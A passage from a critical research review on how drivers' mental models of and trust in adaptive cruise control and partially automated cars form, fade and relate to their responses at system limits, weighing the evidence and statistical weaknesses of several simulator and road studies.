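The evidence that limits fade from drivers' mental models when drivers don't encounter them is suggestive but narrow. It comes from two studies with 66 participants in total, both by researchers at Chemnitz University of Technology, using a mental-model questionnaire that Beggiato developed for the project. The limits in the simulator study were fictitious, so the evidence about real limits comes from 15 people on one route. The researchers also describe the result cautiously in both studies, writing that limits drivers didn't encounter "tended" to disappear.

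The method might understate the effect, because the repeated questionnaires reminded participants of the system's possible limits. Owners get no such reminder, so fading could be stronger in ordinary life than in the study. However, a lower score on an item does not necessarily mean that a driver has lost true knowledge. Someone who reads that ACC may have trouble on bends and then drives the same gentle bends ten times without trouble has learned something correct about gentle bends.

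Other studies of owners provide only indirect evidence. An NHTSA evaluation of ACC interfaces tested early adopters of ACC, whose trust had grown with experience, although they did not seem to have become more complacent. Only two participants understood that the system in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. The others may have forgotten this limit, or they may never have read about it. The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* reports that new owners knew somewhat more about ACC after six months, so knowledge does not always fade with driving.

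Drivers' understanding of a limit therefore probably weakens when nothing reminds them of it. It is much less certain that uneventful driving is the cause, and two months is short compared with how long people use a car. The dissertation recommends periodic reminders on the car's display, which would make sense whether or not uneventful driving is the cause.

### Wary drivers and trusting drivers

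In the simulator, the three groups' mental models became more similar over the three drives. Initial differences in people's trust may last longer. Manchon and colleagues sent a nine-item trust questionnaire to 90 people and invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 most distrustful into a simulator. The simulated car had Level 4 automation and cruised at 130 km/h on a quiet motorway while participants could read, use their phones or play games on a tablet. They could not take back control, so everyone experienced the same 30-minute drive.

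The trusting drivers watched the road 28.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43.4 per cent for the distrustful ones. Drivers could legitimately look away because the system was Level 4, so the distrustful group relied on it less than its design allowed. Their extra watching did not correct for any real weakness in the system. In a Level 2 car, it would be closer to what the driver ought to do.

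Both groups glanced at the road and the instruments less often in the second ten minutes than in the first, with no further drop in the third. Their glances levelled off sooner than trust did on the German route, but people in a simulator know they can't be hurt, and Manchon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the change may come from getting used to the simulator rather than from trusting the automation.

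Gender, rather than trust, may explain part of the difference between the groups. Fourteen of the 20 trusting drivers were men and 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, and gender was associated with where people looked in one of the study's analyses. The difference in time spent watching the road was also barely statistically significant, and the difference in time spent looking at other activities was not significant.

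Trust rose in both groups. On a nine-item scale from 1 to 6, the distrustful drivers gained 0.77 points and the trusting ones 0.08. Half an hour of good performance may not fully explain the distrustful drivers' larger gain, because selecting people for extreme scores produces some of this pattern automatically. Someone who scores very low one day will tend to score nearer the average the next, because part of any score is chance. The results would look the same if everyone's trust had risen by about 0.4 points and each group had also moved about 0.35 points towards the middle. On a single question about trusting the system's decisions, the gains were 0.95 and 0.60 points, a difference that was not significant.

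The gap between the groups persisted. On the single question, it was 1.8 points before the drive and about 1.5 after. The drive lasted thirty minutes, far less than the three and a half hours the German drivers needed, so the gap might have closed with more driving. If the car performs well, the wary drivers see more of its successes because they watch more, which is some reason to expect the gap to close.

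The drive also included two alarming events, both of which the car handled. It braked hard and changed lanes before roadworks, and it braked harder behind a slow lorry, where it waited for a gap in the traffic. A sound and a symbol announced each event five seconds ahead. Participants trusted the car less after the lorry than after the roadworks. Those who met the roadworks first gained trust early, lost it after the lorry, and regained it during the ten quiet minutes that followed. Those who met the lorry first gained trust only later.

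Ten uneventful minutes were enough to restore trust among the drivers who had just been frightened, even though those minutes gave them almost no information about how the car would handle another lorry. The ratings don't show whether the drivers regained trust because the car had coped the first time, which would be reasonable, or because their alarm had worn off.

### Trust in situations the driver has not met

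There is some evidence from the Dutch ministry employees that drivers' trust in a system can improve with experience even for situations they have not tried. This would mean that they learn about it from more than what they have seen it do. After filling in the first questionnaire, the employees heard a presentation about partial automation and went out in two of the cars. Each person drove for about 20 minutes on motorway, urban and rural roads, and also rode as a passenger. An expert in the front seat explained the functions, encouraged people to use them and made sure that nobody relied on them dangerously. The participants repeated the questionnaire straight afterwards and two weeks later, rating how much they agreed that they trusted the car to handle the situation and would not need to take over.

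| Situation | Met on the drive? | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motorway traffic | Yes | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | Yes | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Motorway bend | By most | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Heavy rain | No | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Deer crosses | No | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Driving at night | No | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
| Following a motorcycle | No | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.15 |

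In situations that participants had met, their trust changed appropriately, rising for tasks the cars did well and falling for bends, where most drivers had felt the car wander. Trust also fell for encountering a deer and for driving at night, which no participant had experienced. Walker and colleagues conclude that driving improves people's inferences about situations they have not met as well as those they have.

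The expert in the passenger seat could instead explain the result. A participant might have worked out from the car's behaviour on bends that it would fail to detect a deer, or might have learned this from the expert or the presentation. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the driving from that of the instruction, and no group received the instruction without the drive. Ordinary owners seldom have an expert beside them, so the result may not apply to people who learn alone.

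A general loss of confidence would also produce these numbers. In all four situations in the table that drivers had not encountered, trust either fell or stayed about the same at first and then fell. To show that drivers had become better at telling situations apart, the study would need to find that trust rose in a situation they had not encountered but the cars could handle. Night driving might have been such a situation, since radar works in the dark and the study offers no evidence that these cars performed worse at night. But trust in night driving also fell, which is hard to count as better calibration.

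The evidence for rain is even weaker. Because they were testing 12 situations, the researchers set a strict significance threshold of 0.004, and they planned to compare individual measurements only where an overall test met it. The overall test for rain gave a p-value of 0.039, so by their own rule they should not have compared the rain measurements. The rating had also partly recovered two weeks later. The deer situation is the best evidence for the conclusion, because the fall in its rating was clear, lasted two weeks and matched what the cars could do.

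The result for the motorcycle situation is harder to explain, because trust barely changed right after the drive but was clearly lower two weeks later. Walker and colleagues suggest that people needed time to think this situation through, but they concede that the drive may not have caused the drop. Trust may also have fallen because the participants, who all worked for the same ministry, talked about the cars afterwards.

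The Dutch and German results seem to conflict, because the Dutch drivers became more cautious about situations they had not met, while the German drivers forgot to be cautious about them. But the studies differed in timing and in what happened between measurements. The Dutch participants had just heard about the cars' abilities from an expert, and the study followed them for two weeks. The Germans had read a manual and then spent two months driving a route where some of the problems it warned about never occurred. A driver could easily go through both stages, leaving the dealer's demonstration with sensible doubts about how the car would handle deer, then losing those doubts after a few months of commuting without meeting any.

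## Does meeting a system's limits in safe conditions correct the mental model?

A driver who meets a rare limit of the system can check a warning that uneventful commuting never tests, and the encounter need not end in a crash. If ACC fails to slow for a cement truck while she is watching the road, she can brake in time. She may learn that the car has trouble with oddly shaped vehicles, or she may just feel less at ease with it. Researchers stage such events safely in simulators, but few of their experiments can tell these two effects apart.

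### Four weekly drives

Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality*, recruited 16 people with little or no experience of ACC. Each drove a simulator four times, about a week apart, and met five staged situations per drive. For eight of the drivers, three of the five were common limits, such as heavy traffic near an exit or a motorcycle cutting in, and two were situations that made no difference to ACC, such as a row of billboards. The other eight met the same common limits, but two rare ones replaced the harmless situations. These included a car straddling two lanes and the cement truck. The researchers used their own judgement to decide which limits were rare. (Pai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency and Quality of Exposure to Adaptive Cruise Control*, published the experiment in a journal, so the two publications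 count as one piece of evidence.)

After each drive, participants rated their agreement with 54 statements about ACC and their confidence in each answer. A confident correct answer could earn up to 15 points and a confident wrong one could lose 30. These are the averages over all four sessions:

| Measure | Common limits only | Common and rare limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score (−30 to 15) | 5.8 | 8.1 |
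| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Mental demand | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Effort | 21.2 | 34.0 |
| Switched ACC off at common limits | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| Switched ACC off at rare limits | not met | 20.3% |
| Switched ACC off in harmless situations | 3.2% | not met |

Both groups' knowledge rose over the sessions, but the drivers who met only common limits took until the fourth session to reach the score the others had after the first.

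The drivers who met rare limits also met more limits, five per drive instead of three, and Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the group's higher scores. But that explanation does not fit the timing of the scores well. The common-limits group had met six limits by the end of its second session, one more than the rare-limits group met in its first, yet its scores caught up only after it had met twelve.

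A more serious problem is that nobody took the test before the first drive. The gap between the groups was there after one session and did not change significantly afterwards. With only eight people in each group, one group could by chance have understood ACC better from the start, which could produce the same pattern. The test itself could also explain the improvement over time, because everyone answered the same 54 statements four times and could have started looking out for what the statements described.

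The scoring adds a further uncertainty because it combines what drivers believe with how sure they are. A driver who is wrong by three points on the agreement scale loses 18 points if her confidence is high, but only 6 if it is medium. If she became less confident about ten such answers without correcting any, her average over 54 statements would rise by about 2.2 points, nearly the whole difference between the groups. Losing confidence in a false belief is useful because it gives her a reason to check, but she still doesn't know where the car will fail.

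The most surprising result is that drivers who had met rare limits switched ACC off at fewer of the common limits, even though they knew more and trusted the system less. The common limits may have seemed minor compared with a swerving car, but Pradhan and colleagues do not think they have enough evidence to say. At the rare limits, these drivers left ACC on in about 51 of 64 cases. The researchers report neither collisions nor reaction times, so it is unclear how often leaving it on was dangerous. Among drivers who switched ACC off, the groups did not differ significantly in how smoothly they then drove. The experiment therefore provides evidence about knowledge and trust, but very little about how drivers respond in a critical situation.

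### Warier or better informed

Pradhan and colleagues leave open whether the lower trust was better calibrated. A lower rating isn't enough to tell, because a driver who has become nervous about everything may give the system the same 3.6 out of 7 as one who has learned to be careful around cement trucks.

The measure d′, which Huang and colleagues used to test whether owners could tell real functions from invented ones, can also distinguish general wariness from knowledge of where the car fails. Suppose a driver intervenes in 30 per cent of the situations that her car can't handle and in 10 per cent of those that it can. An alarming event might make her warier in general and raise these rates to 50 and 22 per cent. She would then catch more of the car's failures, but her d′ would still be about 0.8, so she would be no better at telling the situations apart. If she instead learned where the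 car fails, the rates might be 50 and 10 per cent, and her d′ would rise to about 1.3.

General wariness is still useful at Level 2, where an unnecessary touch of the brake usually does little harm. But wariness is tiring, and it protects the driver only while it lasts.

Calculating d′ requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the same drivers. Pradhan's common-limits group had both. The drivers who met rare limits never encountered a harmless situation, so it is unknown how often they would have switched ACC off unnecessarily, and their d′ can't be compared with the other group's. Knowledge improved from session to session in both groups over the four weeks, but trust did not change significantly, which shows that the two can change separately.

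*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring whether people know when a car will fail. In the study, 42 students watched videos of a simulated Level 3 car. In the first ten videos, the car either never failed or always failed. It then failed in one, four or six of the next 20, depending on the session. Each video paused before the outcome so that the student could say whether to take over.

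The students' trust ratings soon matched the car's actual success rate, whichever videos they had seen first. Their takeover choices depended more on the first ten videos. Students who had started with ten successes made choices that more often matched what the car did. That alone does not show they understood the car better, because when the car fails once in 20 videos, someone who never takes over is right 95 per cent of the time. Separate figures for the failures and the successes would have shown whether the students could tell them apart. The students watched the videos on a call with the researchers, so the experiment measured stated choices rather than responses at the wheel.

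### How quickly trust comes back

Kraus and colleagues measured how single events affected trust in two simulator experiments. Participants sat in a Level 3 car that overtook slower traffic by itself while they played a game on a tablet. In the first experiment, 31 people rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtakes. Partway through, everyone had to respond to a takeover request. Average trust dropped by about a quarter of a point and returned to its previous level after the next overtake.

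Sixteen of the participants then experienced a malfunction, in which the car signalled a fault, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, but rose to 5.74 after one more overtake. By the seventh overtake, it did not differ significantly from the trust of people who had seen no malfunction. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) also found that trust fell immediately after a failure and then recovered fully.

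The ratings fit two explanations. These drivers may have forgotten the lesson, since one more successful overtake should have made little difference if they judged the car by how often it had failed. But they had also seen it fail with a signal and a safe stop, and someone who had feared a crash could reasonably trust it more after that. Kraus and colleagues did not test whether participants knew where the system would fail, and they suggest that future studies add measures of behaviour.

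A takeover request near the end had a longer-lasting effect. In the group that had seen no malfunction, trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12, then to 5.02 at the final rating, after more automated driving. In the other group, it fell from 5.99 to 5.80 and then to 5.50. The final questionnaire had seven items instead of five, which may explain part of the last drop. Kraus and colleagues don't know whether repeated requests do lasting damage to trust or whether trust would have recovered with more time.

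Their second experiment, with 47 people, tested the effect of advance information. The researchers told some participants that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors, and that the car would then stop safely. These participants also experienced a malfunction during practice. When one occurred during the main drive, their average trust fell by 0.08 points, from 5.75 to 5.67, compared with 0.47 points among people who had neither the explanation nor the practice.

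The explanation probably mattered more than the practice. Everyone in the first experiment had also practised with a malfunction, but without being told the reason for it, and their trust still fell when another occurred. The evidence is thin, though, because the two groups that saw a malfunction in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people. Kraus and colleagues also tested the fall in each group separately and found a significant pattern in only one, which is weaker evidence than showing that the two groups differed.

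If the effect is real, trust ratings are harder to interpret than usually assumed. A driver who knows about glare from white trucks can be careful near them and still trust the car elsewhere, so her overall trust may not fall when the predicted fault occurs. Another driver's trust might stay just as high because he dismissed the fault. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have had to check whether informed participants watched the road more closely near white trucks.

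A fall in trust may also come more from emotion than from learning about the system. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) reports that automation errors significantly reduced trust and that confidence, which the study treats as an emotion, helped explain the reduction. A driver can lose confidence in a car without better understanding what went wrong.

### Practice with takeover requests

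Drivers can also practise responding to the takeover requests of a Level 3 system. In a simulator study published in 2017, Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems compared drivers who had no preparation with drivers who had read or heard a description of takeover requests, practised one, or done both. Preparation helped more in the first takeover of the test than in the second. By the second, even the unprepared drivers had experienced a takeover, which may have taught them much of what the others had learned from practising.

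Trust rose during the drive in all four groups and was highest, both before and after, among drivers who had received no preparation. They had less reason to expect interruptions and the most to gain from practice. Unlike most of the experiments on harmless failures, this one measured how people took over, but only in response to a signal. A driver can learn to grab the wheel at a chime without knowing why they need to take over.

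In *Trust in Automation – Before and After the Experience of Take-over Scenarios* (2015), Gold, Körber and colleagues had 72 people aged 19 to 79 use a simulated Level 3 car at 120 km/h. Each participant met three system limits that required a takeover. Afterwards, participants trusted the automation more but rated its safety benefits lower, a difference that a single trust score would miss. Since nobody drove without takeovers, the experiment can't show whether meeting the limits raised trust or trust rose despite them.

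Measuring only before and after also misses changes in between. Ayoub and colleagues describe earlier work by Hergeth's group in which the first takeover request strongly reduced trust, which then grew through the eighth. They also cite a study by Schwarz and colleagues in which people whose first drive contained no requests did not lower their trust when they met some on a second drive. An uneventful start may therefore make later limits less instructive, although these drivers could also have kept their trust because they saw the requests as the system working properly.

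Takeover requests do not seem to make people watch the road much more. In 2022, *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* reported on drivers who received four requests in one drive on public roads. Their attention to the road did not change significantly from one request to the next. If anything, they watched it slightly more before the first request than before later ones. Some drivers hardly looked away, while others looked away most of the time, which would be a bad habit to carry into a Level 2 car.

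### When the request is wrong or never comes

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe two simulator studies of a Level 2 car in city traffic. When they designed the studies, they considered that announced limits might make drivers more careful or might teach them to rely on warnings instead of watching.

In one study, 22 people made five drives of 25 minutes with a system that handled the whole route. In the other, 23 people drove the same route but met five limits per drive, including junctions, heavy rain and a postal van in the lane. Four seconds before the system switched off at each limit, a message and a sound signalled them to take over. Near the end of the fifth drive in both studies, the system failed without warning. It drove towards a construction barricade while the display showed it as active.

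Drivers who met the system's limits reported lower trust than those who did not, averaging 3.21 compared with 3.54. But they already had significantly lower trust before the first drive, and the gap between the groups did not change significantly afterwards. The groups also came from two studies run several months apart with different volunteers, so people were not randomly assigned to them. These results give reason to doubt Nkusi and colleagues' conclusion that meeting limits calibrates trust.

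Drivers who had met the system's limits and those who had not both looked away from the road about 20 per cent of the time, so meeting limits did not increase the time drivers spent watching it. Those who had met limits spent more time looking at the instrument panel, where the takeover messages appeared. They probably spent some of that time reading the messages, but the difference also fits the worry that drivers learn to look for a warning. In the silent failure, the panel showed no sign of trouble.

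Nkusi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that experiencing the system's limits improved how drivers intervened. Of the 22 drivers who had never encountered a limit, 19 intervened only after passing a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before the barricade, and two hit the barricade. All of them had a camera-based monitoring system that warned them after they looked away for five seconds.

Inaccurate information can make drivers comply with fewer takeover requests without changing the trust they report. In 2023, *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* described an experiment in which an assistant in the car gave information that was accurate either 67 or 100 per cent of the time. When drivers had to ask for the information, they complied with fewer takeover requests if it was less accurate. Accuracy made no difference to compliance when the assistant volunteered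 what was happening and why. Reported trust did not change in either case. Unprompted explanations may therefore keep drivers complying even when the explanations are often wrong, a drawback of the transparency that seemed to help in Kraus's experiment.

A driver can also miss a failure and so learn nothing from it. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) exposed 38 people in a Level 3 simulator to two screen failures: the turn signals silently disappearing from the displays, and a ransomware attack taking over the screen. Trust fell after the failures, and more drivers took control after the ransomware than after the missing signals. Both faults were in the display, so taking over shows that drivers were cautious, but not that they understood whether the car could still steer.

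### One event or a class of events

Suppose again that ACC fails to slow for a cement truck. The driver could conclude that it misses cement trucks, vehicles with unusual outlines, slow vehicles in general, or anything on that hill. One failure fits all of these rules, so she needs contrasting cases to choose between them, such as ACC correctly following an ordinary lorry on the same hill. Everyday driving may supply the contrast, but only if she remembers the failure and thinks to compare.

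How a driver explains a failure probably affects how far she generalises from it. Ayoub and colleagues cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which errors inside the automation, such as a sensor fault, reduced trust more than external problems such as roadblocks. A driver who blames the sensor may expect trouble on every road, while one who blames the road may expect none elsewhere. Either could be wrong, since many limits depend on both the sensor and the surroundings, as with glare from a white truck.

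Pradhan and colleagues report one average for all 54 statements in their questionnaire, so their results don't show whether meeting the rare limits taught drivers a general rule. Separate scores could have provided some evidence, because the questionnaire included statements about potholes and about a truck with a pole sticking out 15 feet behind it, neither of which drivers met in the simulator. Better answers to these would suggest that drivers had learned a general rule, while better answers about oddly shaped vehicles might only reflect a memory of the cement truck. Pradhan and colleagues say that a larger sample would help to show which parts of drivers' understanding improved.

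Behaviour on a familiar route has the same weakness. The drivers in Beggiato and Krems's simulator who learned to prepare for a difficult situation after meeting it once could have remembered where it occurred on the repeated route without understanding its cause.

Generalising from one function of the car to another is harder still. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats whether experience with one capability gives people accurate expectations about another as an open question. It suggests varying the quality of a car's advice separately from the quality of its driving, and observing what people delegate and monitor. It also warns that a successful conversation after a driving failure could restore people's acceptance of the car before its driving has improved.

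A fairly simple experiment could test what drivers learn from meeting a limit safely. After that first encounter, researchers could show them a new limit of the same kind and a similar-looking situation that the car can handle. Drivers who have learned the rule behind the limit should intervene only at the new limit. Those who have become warier in general should intervene in both situations, and those who remember only the original event should intervene in neither.

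Nkusi's barricade comes closest to such a test, because it was new to everyone. Apart from the postal van, it had little in common with the limits drivers had met before. But there was no similar obstacle that the car could handle, so any benefit from experience of limits may have come from a better understanding of the system, greater alertness or more practice at taking the wheel.

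## Do drivers who understand the system better respond better at its limits?

In the simulator experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, drivers who had met rare limits knew more about ACC than the others, but they switched it off at fewer of the common limits. This fits poorly with the theory that a better mental model leads to a better response. A direct test must first establish what drivers know or expect, then record what they do when the system reaches a limit. Four studies published between 2015 and 2022 did this, three with ACC and one with a Level 2 car, and their results conflict.

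### Knowledge taught just before the drive

Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety*, set out to compare people who understood adaptive cruise control (ACC) well with people who did not. They gave 231 volunteers a four-question quiz. Those with three or four right answers could join the "strong" group, those with none or one could join the "weak" group, and the 91 with two could not take part. The researchers recruited 80 people and analysed the results of 78, 39 in each group.

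The researchers then used training to widen the gap in knowledge between the groups. The weak group saw slides on how to switch ACC on, set the speed and switch it off. The strong group saw diagrams from an owner's manual and explanations of what ACC cannot do. During a 20-minute practice drive, a researcher in the car answered the strong group's questions in more detail. On a test straight afterwards, the strong group averaged 93 per cent and the weak group 66 per cent. On the 15 questions about limits, they averaged 92 and 47 per cent. Guessing would earn about 40 per cent on those questions, since twelve were true-or-false and three were open, so the weak group knew very little about where ACC fails.

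Everyone then drove for about 40 minutes with ACC on. In three events, ACC did not respond to something in the lane. In two of them, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle in one and roadworks in the other. In the third, a vehicle the driver had followed for about six minutes drifted towards the shoulder, and ACC lost track of it. In the motorcycle and drifting-vehicle events, the simulated car sped up towards 70 mph.

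The strong group was more likely to switch ACC off for the motorcycle, but not for the other two events. Nearly everyone switched it off at the roadworks. Among drivers who did switch it off, the strong group acted sooner and kept further from the obstacle, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.07 for time and 0.04 for distance). Test scores also correlated with how quickly drivers switched ACC off (−0.31 to −0.36), accounting for 10 to 13 per cent of the variation.

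There were eight collisions, five in the weak group and three in the strong group. Seven were with the motorcycle, five in the weak group and two in the strong group. If both groups were equally likely to hit it, a split at least this uneven would occur about 43 per cent of the time. Gaspar and colleagues write that differences in understanding "clearly impacted driving safety and performance", which is too strong a claim for these figures.

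A later analysis of the same drivers gives stronger evidence that better understanding helps. The original response times excluded drivers who steered around the obstacle with ACC still on. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) instead timed each driver's first response, whether braking or steering. On this measure, the strong group was significantly faster in all three events, with the clearest difference in the motorcycle event.

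Knowledge may not explain why the strong group was faster. Eighteen people in that group had driven a car with ACC before, compared with three in the weak group, and Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the training from existing differences between participants. The strong group might simply have contained more alert drivers.

A fourth event provides some evidence against this. The car ahead moved aside to reveal a vehicle doing 30 mph, and this time ACC did brake. More alert drivers should have been quicker here too, but the groups took about the same time to switch ACC off. The strong group was still more likely to do so, since only nine of its members left ACC on, against 16 in the weak group. Part of the benefit of training may therefore have been the general wariness that also leads drivers to intervene when the car can cope. (Wariness was reasonable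 in this event, because a driver closing on another car at 40 mph can't be sure that ACC will brake hard enough.)

Knowledge could also help by changing where drivers look before anything happens. *Advanced vehicle technology*, another simulator study of 78 people using ACC, found that those with more accurate mental models looked at the road ahead more often early in normal driving. Such drivers might see a motorcycle sooner, whether or not they are quicker to realise that ACC is not responding to it. But this benefit would last only as long as they kept looking at the road more often, and the drive in Gaspar's experiment was over within an hour of the lesson.

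### What owners learn in six months

Carney and colleagues used almost the same test to find out how much people learn about ACC by owning it. They recruited 39 drivers who had bought their first car with ACC in the previous six weeks and tested them six times over 24 weeks. Thirty-seven completed the tests.

| Week | Functions (%) | Limits (%) | Confidence (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 57.5 | 2.8 |
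| 2 | 88.5 | 60.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 90.2 | 64.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 65.6 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 3.4 |

The owners knew from the start what ACC does. Their knowledge of its limits improved by about eight points, mostly in the first four weeks, but the gain narrowly missed statistical significance. They answered the same questions three times in those weeks, so some of the gain may have come from repeating the test. The study may also have missed some early learning. In the German road study, trust, acceptance and skill levelled off after about three and a half hours of driving, and many of the ACC owners had probably driven that long before their first test.

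The owners' confidence rose much more clearly than their knowledge. Between the fourth week and the last, their score on the system's limits rose by little more than one point, while their confidence kept growing. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since each drive without trouble makes drivers surer of what they already believe. But answering the same questions for the sixth time could also have made them feel more certain.

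In the journal version of the study, *Longer-term exposure vs training*, Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022) conclude that drivers who had used the system for six months knew less about it than drivers given a short but extensive introduction. The owners scored 66 per cent on the system's limits, and Gaspar's strong group scored 92. But the comparison favours the introduction, because Gaspar and colleagues chose the strong group for knowing more to begin with and tested it minutes after the lesson. Nobody has retested those drivers after six months, when they might have forgotten much of what they learned.

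Experienced users can also have serious gaps in their understanding of the system. For a doctoral thesis, *Driver's behavioural adaptation to the use of Advanced Cruise Control (ACC)*, Bianchi Piccinini (2014) lent a Volvo fitted with cameras to nine Portuguese drivers who already used ACC. The thesis reports six drivers' answers about bad weather, and three of those six were sure, wrongly, that ACC works in any weather. Only one driver knew that ACC can't always detect a car that cuts in.

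The cameras recorded three such cut-ins, and each time the driver reacted quickly enough to avoid a crash. At least some drivers can therefore respond well to a limit they did not know about, perhaps because a car pulling in just ahead is hard to miss.

### Confident and wrong

The owners differed widely, which the averages don't show. Carney and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their knowledge and confidence in the last test. The starting values in this table are each group's final average minus its reported change.

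| Group at the end | Owners | Knowledge, first to last test (%) | Confidence, first to last test (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 75 to 91 | 3.0 to 3.7 |
| Strong but less confident | 8 | 63 to 88 | 2.9 to 3.0 |
| Weak but confident | 12 | 71 to 67 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Weak and less confident | 7 | 63 to 52 | 2.5 to 2.8 |

The 12 owners in the "weak but confident" group are the most worrying. They started with slightly more knowledge than the average owner, learned nothing overall in six months, and ended almost as confident as the best-informed group. Drivers this confident have little reason to read the manual. In 2020, Lenneman and colleagues found a similar group among people learning to use driver assistance and called them "misinformed".

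Carney and colleagues formed the groups in a way that exaggerates these changes. Sorting people by one set of scores makes their other scores look closer to the average, as in Manchon's trust experiment. Chance alone could therefore produce some of the fall in knowledge and some of the rise in confidence. The sorting cannot explain the rise in confidence across all 37 owners, but it makes the fall in knowledge among the two weak groups hard to interpret.

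Some of the answers marked wrong may also have been right for the owner's own car. The owners all took the same test, although their cars had different ACC systems. One statement on the test was that ACC can be activated at a standstill, which is true of only some systems. An owner who had regularly done this would have good reason to be confident that the statement was true.

Drivers can feel better informed without having learned about a system's limits. In Gaspar's weak group, 36 of 39 people said their knowledge of ACC's functions and limits had improved during the session, although their slides covered only the controls. New owners who spend ten minutes at the dealership learning the controls may leave with the same impression.

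Too few owners took part in the driving test for Carney and colleagues to compare the four groups. They therefore could not check whether overconfident owners, who would presumably be slowest to doubt the car, respond worst in an emergency.

### General scores and specific beliefs

Twenty-seven of the owners drove the simulator at the end of the six months; the pandemic kept most of the others away. The 27 faced the same events as Gaspar's drivers, and their test scores did not predict how soon they braked or steered in any of the three events that ACC did not respond to.

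Carney and colleagues think the sample was probably too small to show a relationship. When the true correlation is zero, a sample of n people will usually give a correlation within about 2/√n of zero, which is 0.38 for 27 people. The correlations in Gaspar's experiment were all smaller than that, so a study of this size could easily miss them. The owners' results are therefore compatible with Gaspar's, but they are equally compatible with no relationship.

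Higher scores also went with faster responses when the owners were combined with Gaspar's two groups. This adds little evidence, because about three-quarters of the people in the combined data came from the first study, which had already shown that pattern.

The owners' scores seem to have varied too much for a narrow range to explain the missing correlation. The averages of the four groups of owners imply a standard deviation of at least 15 points, and the averages of Gaspar's two groups, which were 27 points apart, imply one of at least 13.5. Unless the scores of the 27 owners who drove the simulator were much closer together than those of all 37, they varied about as much as those in the first study.

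The reasons for the variation may matter more than its size. In Gaspar's experiment, a high score usually meant that someone had just seen a diagram of what ACC can't do. An owner with the same score might have read the manual months ago and then watched the car slow down correctly hundreds of times. Seppelt and Victor distinguish between a general mental model and an applied one. The owner may answer test questions from the general model but use the pedals according to the applied one. The two models are likely to agree in someone who has just had a lesson and has barely used the system.

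The comparison between groups is weak evidence for the same conclusion. When the vehicle ahead drifted out of ACC's field of view, the owners responded about as fast as the strong group and faster than the weak one. They were slower than the strong group to respond to the motorcycle, and did not differ significantly from either group at the roadworks. Perhaps most owners have felt ACC lose a car on a bend and speed up, but few have come up behind a slow motorcycle on a motorway, so ordinary driving may have prepared them for the first event but not the second. This is a guess, because nobody tested the owners' driving when they first bought their cars. They also had to use an unfamiliar ACC system in the simulator.

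A total score is a crude measure of what a driver believes about any one event. Only a few of the 23 questions concerned motorcycles, for example, so an owner could score 90 per cent and still be sure that ACC would detect a motorcycle.

In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) compared 13 experienced ACC users with 13 similar drivers who had never used it. Everyone drove a simulated motorway twice, once with ACC and once without, and in each drive met a stationary car in their lane. The researchers call this an ACC failure, but a stationary car is a typical system limit. Both groups came closer to a collision with ACC than without it, so experience with the system did not remove the added risk.

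Before the drive with ACC, participants filled in a trust questionnaire and the mental-model questionnaire that Beggiato and Krems had used. Among the ACC users, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found a large negative correlation between drivers' beliefs about ACC in this situation and the safety margin they kept. Apparently, the more users expected ACC to deal with the stationary car, the closer they came to hitting it. Trust in the system had no detectable effect. After the drive, the drivers' mental models were more accurate, but their trust had not changed.

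This is the best evidence that a specific false belief leads to a worse response, but it rests on 13 men whom the researchers found through a Volvo dealer. With so few participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a published result will usually look large even if the true relationship is much weaker. The result for trust is also less informative than it seems, because the belief concerned this one situation, whereas the trust questionnaire covered ACC as a whole. It would be fairer to compare the belief with how far drivers trust ACC to stop for a stationary vehicle.

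Gaspar's and Carney's data could help show whether specific beliefs matter, since their test includes a statement about whether ACC correctly detects motorcycles. If such beliefs matter, drivers' answers to that statement should predict their response to the motorcycle better than their total score does, and should be a much weaker predictor of their response to the roadworks.

### Raised and lowered expectations

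Drivers can also expect more or less of a car without knowing more about its limits. In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) studied this at Virginia Tech with 96 drivers and a real Level 2 car. They told half of the drivers that they would probably have to correct the steering, and the other half that they would have to only in rare circumstances. They had also modified the car so that it either steered well or wandered in its lane and needed help on bends, so for half of the drivers the description did not match the car.

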